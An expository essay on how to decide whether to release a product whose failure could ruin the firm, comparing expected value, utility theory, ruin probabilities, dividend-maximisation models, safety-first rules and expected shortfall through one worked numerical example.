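# Deciding on risky releases when failure could end the actor: ruin, growth-rate and safety-budget criteria

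## The decision: a risky action, a limited reserve and a loss that ends operations

Some actions will probably bring a gain but carry a small chance of a loss large enough to end the actor's operations. An insurer that writes too many policies along one coastline faces this risk, as does a company about to release a new drug, aircraft or AI system. Insurance mathematicians, economists and decision theorists have proposed several criteria for ranking the options or ruling some out. One criterion is to pick the option with the best average result. Others cap the probability of ruin, maximise the long-run growth of wealth, or set a total limit on catastrophe risk across a series of actions. These criteria lead to different choices even in cases described by only a few numbers.

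Much of the disagreement between the criteria is over whether to take the actor's own wealth into account. Doing so makes good sense for an investor who stakes part of her own money and can earn it back after a bad year. It is much less clear that it makes sense when the loss is total or irreparable, or falls mostly on people who never agreed to the bet.

### Terms

The *reserve* is how much of its own wealth the actor can lose before it must stop operating. A firm with $140 million of assets and $40 million of debts has a reserve of $100 million. *Ruin* is a loss that exhausts the reserve and ends operations for good. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use the standard example of a gambler who loses his entire fortune and so cannot return to the game. A *catastrophic loss* is at least as large as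 the reserve and may be far larger, such as a $5,000 million accident at a firm with a $100 million reserve. *Outside harm* is the part of a loss that other people bear. If that firm pays out its entire reserve after the accident, the outside harm is the remaining $4,900 million.

*Expected value* is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. Early writers on probability took this number to be what a gamble is worth to anyone. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 that the worth of a gamble depends on what the money would do for the person who gets it (*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, translated from Latin, 1954).

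Bernoulli's objection leads to the *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that options can be ranked by the expected value of that number. Gabriel Cramer, a contemporary whose letter Bernoulli quotes, tried the square root of the sum of money. On Cramer's rule, $100 has a utility of 10, so the coin toss has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for sure. Anyone with such a function is *risk-averse*. The usual definition, from which *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) starts, is that a risk-averse person prefers $50 for sure to an even chance of $0 or $100. In the orthodox theory, being risk-averse is the same as having a concave utility function, in which each further dollar adds less utility than the one before.

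John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, measured utilities by asking which lotteries a person would accept. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between a middling outcome and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 3/4. Ruin can go on this scale too, as a very bad outcome but not an infinitely bad one. If a firm would swap its present position for a gamble between success and ruin only when the chance of success was at least 999 in 1,000, then, with success at 1 and ruin at 0, its present position has a utility of 0.999. A gamble with a 99 percent chance of success has a utility of only 0.99, so the firm should turn it down.

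According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but risk aversion is one of four major challenges to it. The objection is that a concave utility curve conflates placing less value on each additional gain with disliking risk itself. Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves and refuses to stake it on an even chance of three copies or none. An analyst concludes that he is averse to risk, but he replies that he has no objection to risk and just has no use for a second copy. Similarly, two boards of directors could refuse the same release, one because extra profit would do little for the firm, the other because it dislikes gambling with the firm's existence. A new use for the money should make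 the first board more willing to approve the release but may not change the second board's position.

There is also evidence that people value eliminating a risk more than reducing it by the same amount. In a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people give up a 10 percent chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million to cut the chance of getting nothing from 1 percent to zero. The same people will not make that trade for an equal cut from a higher starting level. No utility function over money reproduces both choices. Stefánsson and Bradley think that some preferences of this kind do not look irrational, and a firm deciding whether to remove its last 1 percent chance of ruin may well share them.

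### The example

A *release* here means putting a product or system into use where its failures can cause real losses. One invented release will serve throughout.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Reserve | $100 million |
| Probability of success | 0.99 |
| Gain on success | $20 million |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.01 |
| Harm in a catastrophe | $5,000 million in total; the actor loses its whole reserve and its operations end |
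| One month of further safety work | Costs $3 million and halves the probability of catastrophe |

The $5,000 million includes the $100 million that the actor loses. In millions of dollars, the expected value of releasing at once, counting all harm, is

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 19.8 − 50 = −30.2.

Abandoning the product has a value of zero, so by this calculation the actor should not release now. Releasing would be wrong even though it goes well 99 times in 100, and a firm that released anyway would most likely make a $20 million profit that it could cite to defend the decision.

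Other criteria lead to different decisions on the same numbers. If the actor counts only what it can itself lose, the release is worth plus $18.8 million, which strongly favors going ahead. A rule that caps the probability of ruin at 2 percent permits the release today, while a cap of 0.1 percent permits it only after four months of safety work. The growth-rate criterion, which ranks options by the expected logarithm of wealth, forbids the release as long as there is any chance of losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the actor has limited its total chance of catastrophe over the next ten years to 1 percent, this release would use up the whole allowance.

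Continued safety work uses up the actor's reserve. After seven months the actor has spent $21 million, more than a successful release would bring in. After 33 months it has spent $99 million and cannot pay for a 34th. The probability of catastrophe is by then below one in 800 billion, but the actor can no longer operate and has released nothing. Each month of work halves the probability without bringing it to zero, so an actor that keeps paying for safety work until the probability is zero is certain to ruin itself. It could instead drop the product early and keep most of its reserve, provided it has another source of income.

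### Large, irreversible and outside losses

The catastrophe in the example is large and irreversible, and most of the harm falls on others. Each of these properties can occur without the other two, though discussions of extreme risk often treat them as one. A fire that costs the firm $60 million is a large loss, but the firm alone bears it and can earn the money back. A flood that destroys the only copy of some old laboratory records causes a permanent loss, but it may be trivial and affects nobody else. A delivery van that knocks down a neighbour's fence harms someone outside the firm, but the damage is small and repairable.

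Whether a loss is catastrophic in the sense defined above depends on its size relative to the reserve of the company that suffers it. A loss of $100 million would end one company but only reduce another's profit for the quarter. The reserve also affects how much of the harm falls on others. The accident would cause a total loss of $5,000 million whoever made the release, but a company able to pay $100 million would leave others to bear $4,900 million, while one able to pay $1,000 million would leave them to bear $4,000 million.

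Irreversibility is harder to define. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. He finds two narrower ideas more useful. The first, from economics, is that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be willing to pay to keep choices open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A postponed release is still available next month, which is part of what the $3 million buys. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from the goods that might compensate for them. Sunstein adds that this does not make them infinitely valuable, but it does mean that the example's single figure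 of $5,000 million is a deliberate simplification.

The size of a harm and its permanence can also call for different precautions. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed separate principles for the two: regulators should buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later, and take special precautions against the worst case when a harm could be catastrophic.

Taleb and colleagues separate ruin from other losses much more sharply. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite gain, so cost-benefit analysis no longer helps. But permanent harm is infinite only if later years do not count for less and less and the thing destroyed would otherwise have lasted forever. Few companies meet that condition, and Taleb and colleagues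 do not claim that they do. They reserve the argument for harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity, and leave it to an individual's preferences whether he bets his farm. The $5,000 million accident is terrible, but the loss is finite, so it still makes sense to multiply it by its probability.

Even a bounded loss is hard to value if it ends operations, because the analyst must decide what the time afterward is worth. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, points out that the rules of a game that stops on failure do not supply this value. The analyst adds it, for example as zero or a fixed penalty, and different choices can reverse the ranking of the same strategies. The figure of minus $30.2 million uses zero, because it leaves out the profits that a surviving firm would have gone on to make,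 known as its *continuation value*. If those profits came to $500 million, a 1 percent chance of losing them would lower the figure by $5 million, to minus $35.2 million. Bernoulli made the same point about a beggar who collects ten ducats a year. He wrote that the beggar will hardly accept fifty ducats on condition that he never beg or earn again, because his capacity to earn is the most valuable thing he has.

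### When the verdict depends on the actor's wealth

A criterion is *wealth-dependent* if its verdict on the same gamble changes with the actor's reserve. Expected value is not wealth-dependent, because the coin toss has an expected value of $50 for everyone. Bernoulli argued against using expected value with the example of a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. He thought that a very poor man who came by the ticket would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He explained the difference by proposing that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Adding up these gains yields a utility equal to the logarithm of wealth.

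His example from marine insurance is closer to a release, since it sets a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Of every hundred ships that sail from Amsterdam to St Petersburg at a certain season, five usually sink. A merchant can insure a cargo worth 10,000 rubles for a premium of 800. Whoever sells him the insurance gains 800 rubles with probability 0.95 and loses 9,200 with probability 0.05, so the expected value is plus 300 rubles whatever the seller's wealth. On the logarithmic rule, the value of the deal depends on that wealth. For someone with 100,000 rubles, the deal is as good as a certain gain of about 275 rubles, but for someone with 10,000 it is as bad as a certain loss of about 518. Bernoulli calculated that a person should sell the insurance only if he has more than 14,243 rubles.

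At 9,200 rubles the loss would take everything the seller has. Bernoulli wrote that anyone who stakes a whole fortune "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain". He allowed for exceptions to his rule but thought them exceedingly rare. For example, a prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value that gain more highly than a poorer man who is free. Such cases may be less rare among companies, since a firm that will close next month unless it finds $20 million is in much the same position as the prisoner.

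A useful criterion for the release decision must specify how much risk is acceptable for a given gain, for instance whether a 1 percent risk is too much for $20 million and whether 0.1 percent would be acceptable. It must also specify the period the risk covers. Taking a 1 percent risk every quarter is more dangerous than taking it once in a company's life, because each release lowers the chance that the company survives them all.

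It also has to settle whose losses count. This issue came up as soon as Daniel Bernoulli showed his paper to his cousin Nicolas, a professor of law. Nicolas did not object to the theory as a guide for a person weighing his own prospects, but he thought the case was different for a third person who, somewhat like a judge, must value the players' prospects with equity and justice. Daniel replied only that he had already discussed the matter in his opening pages, where he had excluded the judge's view and left each person to value a risk according to his own finances. Nicolas was discussing people who had chosen to play, whereas the people who would bear $4,900 million of the release's $5,000 million loss have not chosen to take part.

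## How likely ruin is, and why the most profitable policy can make it certain

In the example, a single release has a 1 in 100 chance of ending the firm. Most firms release more than once, and the danger over a long run of risky actions depends on how large each loss is compared with the reserve. A moderate reserve can make ruin unlikely however long the firm operates, provided every loss is small, but ruin is eventually certain if a single loss can exceed any reserve the firm could build. Even a firm that could survive indefinitely may be certain to fail if it tries to maximise what it pays its owners, because it keeps paying out the reserve that would have protected it.

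### Small bets

Blaise Pascal put an early version of the problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. In the simplest modern version, a gambler stakes one unit at a time, winning one unit with probability p and losing one with probability q = 1 − p, and she plays until she has nothing left. Let x be the probability that she ever falls one unit below her present level. Either she loses the next bet, or she wins it and must then fall two units, one after the other. Each of those falls again has probability x, because the bets never change. So

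x = q + p × x^2.

The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = q/p. If p is one half or less, the right one is x = 1, and ruin is certain. If p is more than one half, her wealth drifts upward and may never come back down, and the right one is x = q/p. To lose a reserve of n units she has to fall by one unit n times over, so the probability of eventual ruin is

(q/p)^n.

With a 51 percent chance of winning each bet, the risk of ruin is (49/51)^50, or about 13.5 percent, for a gambler with 50 units, and about 1.8 percent for one with 100. Every 17 extra units roughly halve the risk. Raising the chance of winning to 52 percent lowers the risk about as much as doubling the reserve from 50 units to 100, so a gambler with 50 units would then also have a 1.8 percent risk of ruin.

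All this assumes a fixed stake. Suppose instead that the gambler raises her stake to a twentieth of her wealth whenever she wins, and never lowers it after a loss. Twenty losses in a row will then ruin her, however rich she has become. If she plays for long enough, such a run is certain to come, so she will go broke even though every bet is in her favor. A company that makes each product bigger than the last, and cannot shrink again after a failure, is in a similar position.

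### Claims of different sizes

Insurers face losses of many sizes. In the model that the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903, and that Harald Cramér took up in the 1930s, an insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and their sizes are independent with an average of μ. After t years the reserve is

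u + c × t − (all claims so far),

and the insurer is ruined when this falls below zero. If the premiums do no more than cover the average claims (c ≤ λμ), ruin is certain, just as it is for the gambler without an edge.

If the premiums are higher than that, and very large claims are rare enough, the probability of ruin is at most e^(−Ru). The number R is the positive solution of

λ × (E[e^(RX)] − 1) = c × R,

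where X is the size of a claim and E stands for the average. This choice of R keeps the average of e^(−R × reserve) constant over time. The quantity starts at e^(−Ru), and it is greater than 1 whenever the insurer is ruined, so if ruin were more likely than e^(−Ru) the average would have had to rise. The gambler's formula has the same basis, since the average of (q/p)^n does not change from one bet to the next.

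Suppose an insurer receives ten claims a year, averaging $1 million each, and collects $11 million a year in premiums. Claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which each extra million makes a claim rarer by the same factor. R is then 1/11. The probability of ruin is about 1 percent with a reserve of $50 million and about 0.01 percent with $100 million.

The bound applies only when R exists, which it does not for heavy-tailed losses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls only slowly as the value grows, for example if a claim exceeds x million dollars with probability 1/(1 + x)^2. The average claim is still $1 million, but the average of e^(RX) is infinite for every positive R. With these claims, the probability of ruin for large reserves is approximately 10/u, with u in millions, or roughly 1 percent for a reserve of $1,000 million. Doubling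 the reserve only halves the risk. With exponential claims, the probability of ruin at the same $1,000 million reserve would be below one in 10^39.

The insurer with exponential claims also usually gets more warning, because it normally fails only after a long run of bad luck, which its managers can watch and perhaps respond to. The insurer with heavy-tailed claims will usually look healthy until a single claim ruins it.

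### A loss larger than any reserve

The release is an extreme case of this second kind. A catastrophe costs $5,000 million, so it ends a firm with $1,000 million in reserve as surely as one with $100 million. Both firms have the same probability of surviving n releases, 0.99^n, which is 0.605 after 50 releases, falls below one half at the 69th, and is 0.366 after 100. A month of safety work before every release raises the probability of surviving 100 releases to 0.606.

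The firm has about an 8 percent chance of becoming rich enough to survive the accident. Starting from $100 million and keeping every gain, it would need 246 successes in a row to own more than $5,000 million. Even then, it would have to pay for the whole accident, so it would lose $30.2 million per release on average and, like the gambler who wins less than half her bets, would be certain to go broke if it kept releasing. To have any chance of lasting forever, the firm has to keep reducing the risk per release fast enough for the sum of all the risks to stay finite.

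### What the firm gives up when it ends

Certain ruin does not make a policy worthless to the actor. Suppose that the firm repeats the release indefinitely, that each $20 million gain arrives one period later and goes straight to the owners, and that they value money one period away at 95 percent of its face value (a discount factor of 0.95). If V is what this policy is worth to them in millions of dollars, then

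V = 0.95 × 0.99 × (20 + V),

which gives V = 316. The owners never see the $100 million reserve again, because it stays in the firm until the catastrophe takes it. If they closed the firm today they would get that $100 million and nothing more. Releasing until ruin is worth three times as much.

The certainty of ruin matters so little here because of the discount factor. About 95 percent of the $316 million comes from the first 50 releases, and the owners place almost no value on what happens later. With no risk of catastrophe, the policy would be worth $380 million, so a danger that is certain to destroy the firm reduces the policy's value by only a sixth.

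The $316 million is also the firm's continuation value, and having it to lose makes the firm more careful. Suppose the firm could take one extra gamble, which offers an immediate $20 million but carries some chance of ruin. Owners who planned to close the firm afterward and take the $100 million would accept up to a 16.7 percent chance of ruin. Owners who planned to keep releasing would accept only about 6 percent.

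But this is not nearly careful enough when most of the harm falls outside the firm. Halving the 1 percent risk of a release saves the owners about $1.6 million in continuation value, but the month of safety work needed to halve it costs $3 million. If they paid for that month before every release, V would fall from $316 million to about $291 million. When all the harm is counted, including harm outside the firm, the same month prevents an average loss of $25 million.

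### A utility function from the firm's own future

In *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game* (1966), Karl Borch derived a curved utility function from the prospect of ruin, whereas Daniel Bernoulli had derived his from what money does for the person who receives it. In Borch's model, a firm earns a random amount each period and must close if its capital becomes negative. It chooses its dividends to maximise their expected discounted value up to the time of ruin. That maximum value, as a function of the firm's capital, then serves as its utility function for every other risky decision.

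In a simple example separate from the release, a firm gains $1 million with probability 0.6 or loses $1 million with probability 0.4 each period. It closes when it has no money left, and its discount factor is 0.95. The best policy is to keep a reserve of up to $3 million and pay out anything above that. Under this policy, the firm is worth the following amounts to its owners.

| Reserve ($ million) | Value to the owners ($ million) | Value added by the last million |
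|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 4.71 | 1.00 |

The owners care only about the expected amount of money, discounted for time. Yet a firm holding $2 million should refuse to toss a fair coin for $1 million, because the toss would reduce its average value from $2.70 million to $2.63 million. Someone who saw only the refusal would conclude that the firm dislikes risk. Borch likewise concluded from his model that decisions which look irrational in isolation can be rational as part of a sequence over time.

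The same small firm is certain to fail because it pays out everything above $3 million, so its reserve never grows large enough to survive three straight losses. The probability of losing in any three given periods is 6.4 percent, and the firm lasts about 21 periods on average. If it never paid a dividend, the gambler's formula would put its risk of ruin at (0.4/0.6)^3, or about 30 percent. It would then have a 70 percent chance of lasting forever, but its owners would never receive anything. As a compromise, the firm could keep a fourth million, which would double its expected life to about 41 periods and reduce its value by about 7 percent.

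### Why the profit-maximising firm goes bankrupt

Radner and Shepp (1996), in *Risk vs. Profit-Potential*, prove a general version of this result. Their firm can also choose from a finite list of operating strategies that differ in average earnings and variance. To maximise expected discounted dividends, it pays no dividends while its reserve is below a critical level and pays out everything above that level. As the reserve rises toward the critical level, the firm switches to strategies with more variance relative to their average earnings. Under this policy, it goes bankrupt in finite time with probability one.

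In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999), the firm's opportunities may also change with its capital. A dollar paid out is worth one dollar to the owners, while a dollar kept in the firm is worth more when the reserve is low, because it helps prevent bankruptcy. The value of a kept dollar falls as the reserve grows. At some finite level it drops to one dollar, and from there on the firm should pay out everything it earns. The reserve therefore never stays above that level, and each time it gets there, a run of losses may take it to zero before it returns. Because the probability of failure is positive and the same in each such cycle, failure is certain and the expected time to failure is finite.

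Dutta and Radner use the theorem to challenge Milton Friedman's well-known 1953 argument that economists can assume firms maximise profits because competition eliminates those that do not. They conclude that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that have not been maximising profits. Such firms must be able to attract investors, which they can do when the market rate of return is lower than the best return they could offer. That gap lets them satisfy investors without maximising profits.

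A fixed dividend is the simplest policy that permits survival. If a firm has average yearly earnings m with variance s, and pays out a constant amount w that is smaller than m, its probability of never failing from a starting reserve y is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

Suppose a company earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and holds a reserve of $100 million. If it pays a dividend of $8 million a year, it has a 63 percent chance of lasting forever. The chance rises to 92 percent if the dividend is $5 million, and falls to zero if it is $10 million or more.

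The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions, that the owners discount the future and that they count only the money they take out of the firm. Dutta and Radner considered defining profit as earnings rather than withdrawals. The firm would then maximise profit by never paying out any money, which they found unacceptable as a description of what investors want. If the owners are more patient, the firm lasts longer but still eventually fails. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the small firm in the table should keep $9 million and would last about 517 periods on average.

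The proof also assumes that every strategy carries some risk and that returns diminish as the firm grows. Under constant or increasing returns, the maximum profit is either zero or infinite, so there is no best policy to study. The proof further assumes that a firm that runs out of capital cannot raise more, which Dutta and Radner defend by pointing to the cost of refinancing. The assumption about risk matters a great deal. Dutta (1991) observes in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* that many models of saving and investment include at least one safe asset, and that under the usual conditions people in those models always avoid bankruptcy.

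The theorem fails if the business can keep growing but something limits how fast the owners can take money out. Radner (1996), in *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, studies a firm with a maximum rate of withdrawal. Once the firm is large enough for its expected earnings to exceed that maximum, it accumulates capital even if the owners withdraw as much as they can, and it has a positive chance of never failing. This chance falls toward zero as the maximum rises without limit. A firm that cannot grow still fails with certainty if the maximum is above its highest expected earnings.

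Dutta also compared an agent who maximises expected utility with one who cares only about surviving. The survival-only agent uses the same strategy at every level of wealth. If the future counts almost as much as the present, that strategy is the one with the highest ratio of average gain to variance. The utility maximiser trades safety for immediate satisfaction, and does so more readily when rich. Dutta's measure of bankruptcy risk gives less weight to later bankruptcies. As starting wealth grows, this risk approaches zero for both agents, but it falls faster for the survival-only agent. When both agents start out very rich, both risks are tiny, but the utility maximiser's is many times the other's.

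Repeated releases end in ruin whatever dividends the firm has paid, because the accident destroys it either way. Keeping more money in the firm would help if it faced many small losses, but does nothing against a $5,000 million accident. Owners who think only of their own profit would take out as much of the reserve as they could before the first release, since leaving it in would not make the firm more likely to survive.

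### Survival against profit in the laboratory

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (2014), Ryan Oprea used paid subjects to test whether people behave like the profit-maximiser in these models. Each subject controlled a cash account that moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, slightly more often up than down. At the start of each period the subject set a barrier, and the computer paid out any cash above it. If the account ran out of cash, it was bankrupt for the rest of the period, but the subject kept earlier withdrawals. The period ended at a random moment, and the subject lost any cash still in the account. Subjects played dozens of periods and earned 5 cents for each point they withdrew beyond the first 30 in a period.

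Oprea used two main sets of parameters. A barrier of 7 maximised expected earnings in both, but it gave a high rate of survival in the first and conflicted sharply with survival in the second. Subjects in the first condition moved decisively toward this barrier. Those in the second persistently set it too high, keeping cash in the account that they would have done better to withdraw.

Oprea's supplement to the paper (2014) shows that ordinary risk aversion does not explain this hoarding. Only the cash left in the account was at risk, since it could drain away or vanish when the period ended, so a cautious subject should have withdrawn more of it. Oprea calculated that the best barrier in the low-survival condition fell from 7 to 6, 4, 2 and finally 0 as subjects became more risk-averse. At 0, the subject withdraws everything immediately, so bankruptcy is certain but her earnings carry no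 risk. The typical hoarder's earnings were lower on average and more variable than they could have been.

Oprea attributes the hoarding to a widespread bias toward survival, which persisted when he changed the feedback, the parameters and the framing. He allows that subjects may have been too averse to losing future chances to earn, which would be a very broad form of loss aversion. If managers share the bias, real firms will last longer than the theorem predicts, but the evidence for that is indirect. A bankrupt subject lost only the rest of one short period, and nobody else was harmed, so the experiment cannot show how people weigh survival when bankruptcy is final or when staying in business endangers others.

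### Cautious or reckless near the boundary

Even a risk-neutral actor can become cautious when close to ruin. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) computes the best policy for an actor that values money in direct proportion to its amount, chooses repeatedly between a safe and a risky action, and stops for good if its reserve runs out. In one case, the safe action adds 1 unit, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The actor still plays safe at the 30 reserve levels nearest to ruin, where a single loss would be fatal or nearly so, and takes the gamble only at higher levels. Near ruin, it gives up an average of about 4 units per step to build a reserve that can survive a loss.

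The pattern reverses when the actor's prospects are bad whatever it does. In another of Chen's cases, the safe action loses 16 units every time, while the risky action wins 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The actor gambles at the 16 levels nearest to ruin, because the safe action would end its operations at the next step, while a win would at least postpone the end. Of the 495 parameter sets Chen examined, 69 described declining prospects like these, and in all 69 the actor gambled when it was closest to ruin. So to predict whether a nearly bankrupt firm will be cautious or reckless, an observer also needs to know whether playing safe would lead it back to health.

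An accident from the release would ruin the firm at any level of reserves it is likely to reach, so playing safe while it builds up reserves would not help it survive the loss. Chen's reason for caution therefore doesn't apply to the release, and the firm's only remaining reason for caution is the continuation value.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, study a different actor, one that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth and is therefore already risk-averse. It stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth on each round of an even-money bet with a 55 percent chance of winning, and must stop if its wealth falls to a set threshold. Without the threshold, the best fraction would be 10 percent (the Kelly fraction). With the threshold, over a very long horizon, the best fraction is 6.8 percent for an actor that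 starts with about 2.7 times the threshold and 8.3 percent for one that starts with about 7.4 times. An observer who did not know about the threshold would mistake the smaller bets for greater risk aversion.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if wealth moves continuously, the best fraction to stake is below 10 percent whenever the threshold is within reach. It can exceed 10 percent only if a loss can jump past the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 and an actor who hits it leaves with 90. If she has 105, stakes 22 percent and loses, her wealth would fall to about 82, but she still leaves with 90. Because she escapes about 8 of her own loss, she can do better by betting more than 10 percent. This requires a loss that overshoots the threshold by more than the cost of being stopped. Here the overshoot is about 18 and the cost is 10. Similarly, a firm that owns $100 million and causes a $5,000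 million accident escapes $4,900 million of the loss.

### Learning the odds without going broke

All these calculations assume that the actor knows the probabilities. Usually it has to learn some of them by acting, and it may be ruined before it has learned enough. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) analyse this with a "bandit" model. In each round, the actor chooses among several options whose average rewards it does not know. It begins with a budget B, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and the process stops if the budget runs out. The paper's motivating example is a trial of two medicines that must end if the patients' results become too bad.

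In the ordinary bandit problem, a good strategy tries every option early on, and the reward it loses by doing so becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows. The possibility of ruin prevents this. If every reward is either 1 or −1 and even the best option succeeds only 60 percent of the time, an actor with a budget of 5 has at least a 1 percent chance of losing the first five rounds and being ruined. That probability does not shrink as the game gets longer, while the gains that ruin would forfeit keep growing. Riou and colleagues show that no strategy can keep its shortfall small relative to the number of rounds in every case. They look instead for strategies that can't be improved in one case without getting worse in another. Such a strategy has to start by favoring options that already look good, explore later, and then return to the best option it has found.

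In the release example, a single failure uses up the entire budget. The firm can learn about the danger from tests and successful releases, but 50 successes in a row would be weak evidence that the risk is below 1 percent per release. If the risk were exactly 1 percent, the firm would still have a 60.5 percent chance of seeing 50 straight successes.

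## Rules that put survival first

In the dividend models, a firm that maximises profit can be certain to fail. An actor that wants to last can first rule out options that aren't safe enough, then choose the one with the highest gain from those that remain. Rules of this kind differ on how much safety is enough and what to do when no option is safe.

### Four rules

A. D. Roy proposed the *safety-first rule* in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952). The investor names a disaster level d, below which things go badly wrong, and chooses the option with the lowest probability of ending below it. Roy did not assume that investors know the whole distribution of outcomes. If they know only the mean m and the standard deviation s, and m is above d, the probability of ending at or below d is at most

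s^2 / (m − d)^2,

and the investor makes this bound as small as possible. For an immediate release with d at zero, the mean final reserve is $118.8 million and the standard deviation is about $11.9 million. The bound is 1.01 percent, barely above the true 1 percent. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) applies Roy's rule to someone who pays into a portfolio and draws on it according to a schedule. With the disaster level at zero, the best portfolio is the one most likely to see the schedule through.

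A *ruin limit* is a cap on the probability of ruin. The actor discards every option above the cap and chooses the remaining option with the highest expected gain. The rule dates to Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), and in 1959 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed a general method for planning under such "chance constraints". Each month of safety work lowers the firm's own expected gain from the release by $2 million to $3 million, so a firm under a cap does only as much as the cap requires.

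A *lexicographic rule* ranks options by the actor's probability of survival and uses gain only to break ties. Under *maximin*, the actor ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Two versions of the firm make the differences easier to see. Both start with $100 million and count only their own losses. One has no debts due. The other's lenders will close it unless it has at least $110 million at the end of the year, so ending with less counts as ruin.

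| Rule | Firm with no debts due | Firm that needs $110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Roy's rule | Abandon the product | Release after three months of safety work |
| Ruin limit of 2 percent | Release today | Release today |
| Ruin limit of 0.1 percent | Release after four months | No option qualifies |
| Strict lexicographic rule | Abandon the product | Release after three months |
| Lexicographic rule with 0.1 percent as "safe enough" | Release after four months | Release after three months |
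| Maximin | Abandon the product | All options tie |

Four months of safety work would leave the indebted firm with $108 million even after a success, so the lenders would close it. Three months would leave it with $111 million and a 0.125 percent risk, the lowest it can reach. Roy's rule and the strict lexicographic rule give the same answers here. They would differ for a firm that could abandon its product either immediately or after spending $3 million on a month of safety work. The risk of ruin is zero either way, so Roy's rule ranks the two options equally, while the lexicographic rule ranks immediate abandonment higher because it saves the money.

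The empty cell under the 0.1 percent cap is a practical problem for people who live close to ruin. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, points out that a farmer may have no technique that is safe enough, in which case a ruin limit gives him no way to choose. Following the economist José Encarnación, Roumasset scores the safety of each technique as

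1 − max(α, probability of ruin),

where α is the acceptable risk. All techniques with a risk of α or less get the same score, and expected profit breaks the tie. If no technique is that safe, the farmer takes the least risky one. Roumasset derives the disaster level from the farm's own circumstances, mainly its necessary expenses and urgent debts. A family that had to sell its water buffalo, for example, might be unable to prepare its land for planting and lose the right to farm it.

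These rules protect only the survival of the actor applying them. If the indebted firm's deadline from its lenders were tomorrow, it would have no time for safety work and would certainly close without a release. Roy's rule would then favor releasing, whether the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent or 90 percent. The calculation leaves out the other $4,900 million of the loss, which other people would bear.

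### The size of the loss

Each ruin limit gives the same result whether the accident does $101 million or $5,000 million of harm, because either amount exhausts the reserve. But when everyone's losses count, the release has an expected value of plus $18.8 million with the smaller accident and minus $30.2 million with the larger one. The loose limit therefore allows a release that does more harm than good on average, and the tight limit blocks one that is worth making.

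Banks have had the same trouble with *value at risk*, which *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes as the minimum loss in a chosen percentage of worst cases. In the worst 2 percent of cases for the release, half are catastrophes and half are successes, so the smallest "loss" is a gain of $20 million. By this measure the release looks safe, however much damage the accident would do.

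Acerbi and Tasche's alternative is *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. At the 2 percent level, in millions of dollars, it is

(0.01 × 5,000 − 0.01 × 20) / 0.02 = 2,490

for the dangerous release and 40.5 for the mild one. A firm that capped its expected shortfall at $100 million could release the mild product today. It would have to work on the dangerous one for five months, which would bring the figure down to about $73 million. But this works only if the firm counts other people's losses. Its own loss can never exceed $100 million, so its own expected shortfall is $40 million in both cases.

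Expected shortfall also handles combined risks better. Suppose two subsidiaries of one company each make a $5,000 million release, with independent risks. Each has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, which is within a cap of 1.5 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99 percent, so the company as a whole exceeds the cap. At the 1.5 percent level, value at risk is minus $20 million for each subsidiary and plus $4,980 million for the pair. Acerbi and Tasche require that the risk of a combination never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts, so they refuse to call value at risk a risk measure. Expected shortfall always meets this requirement.

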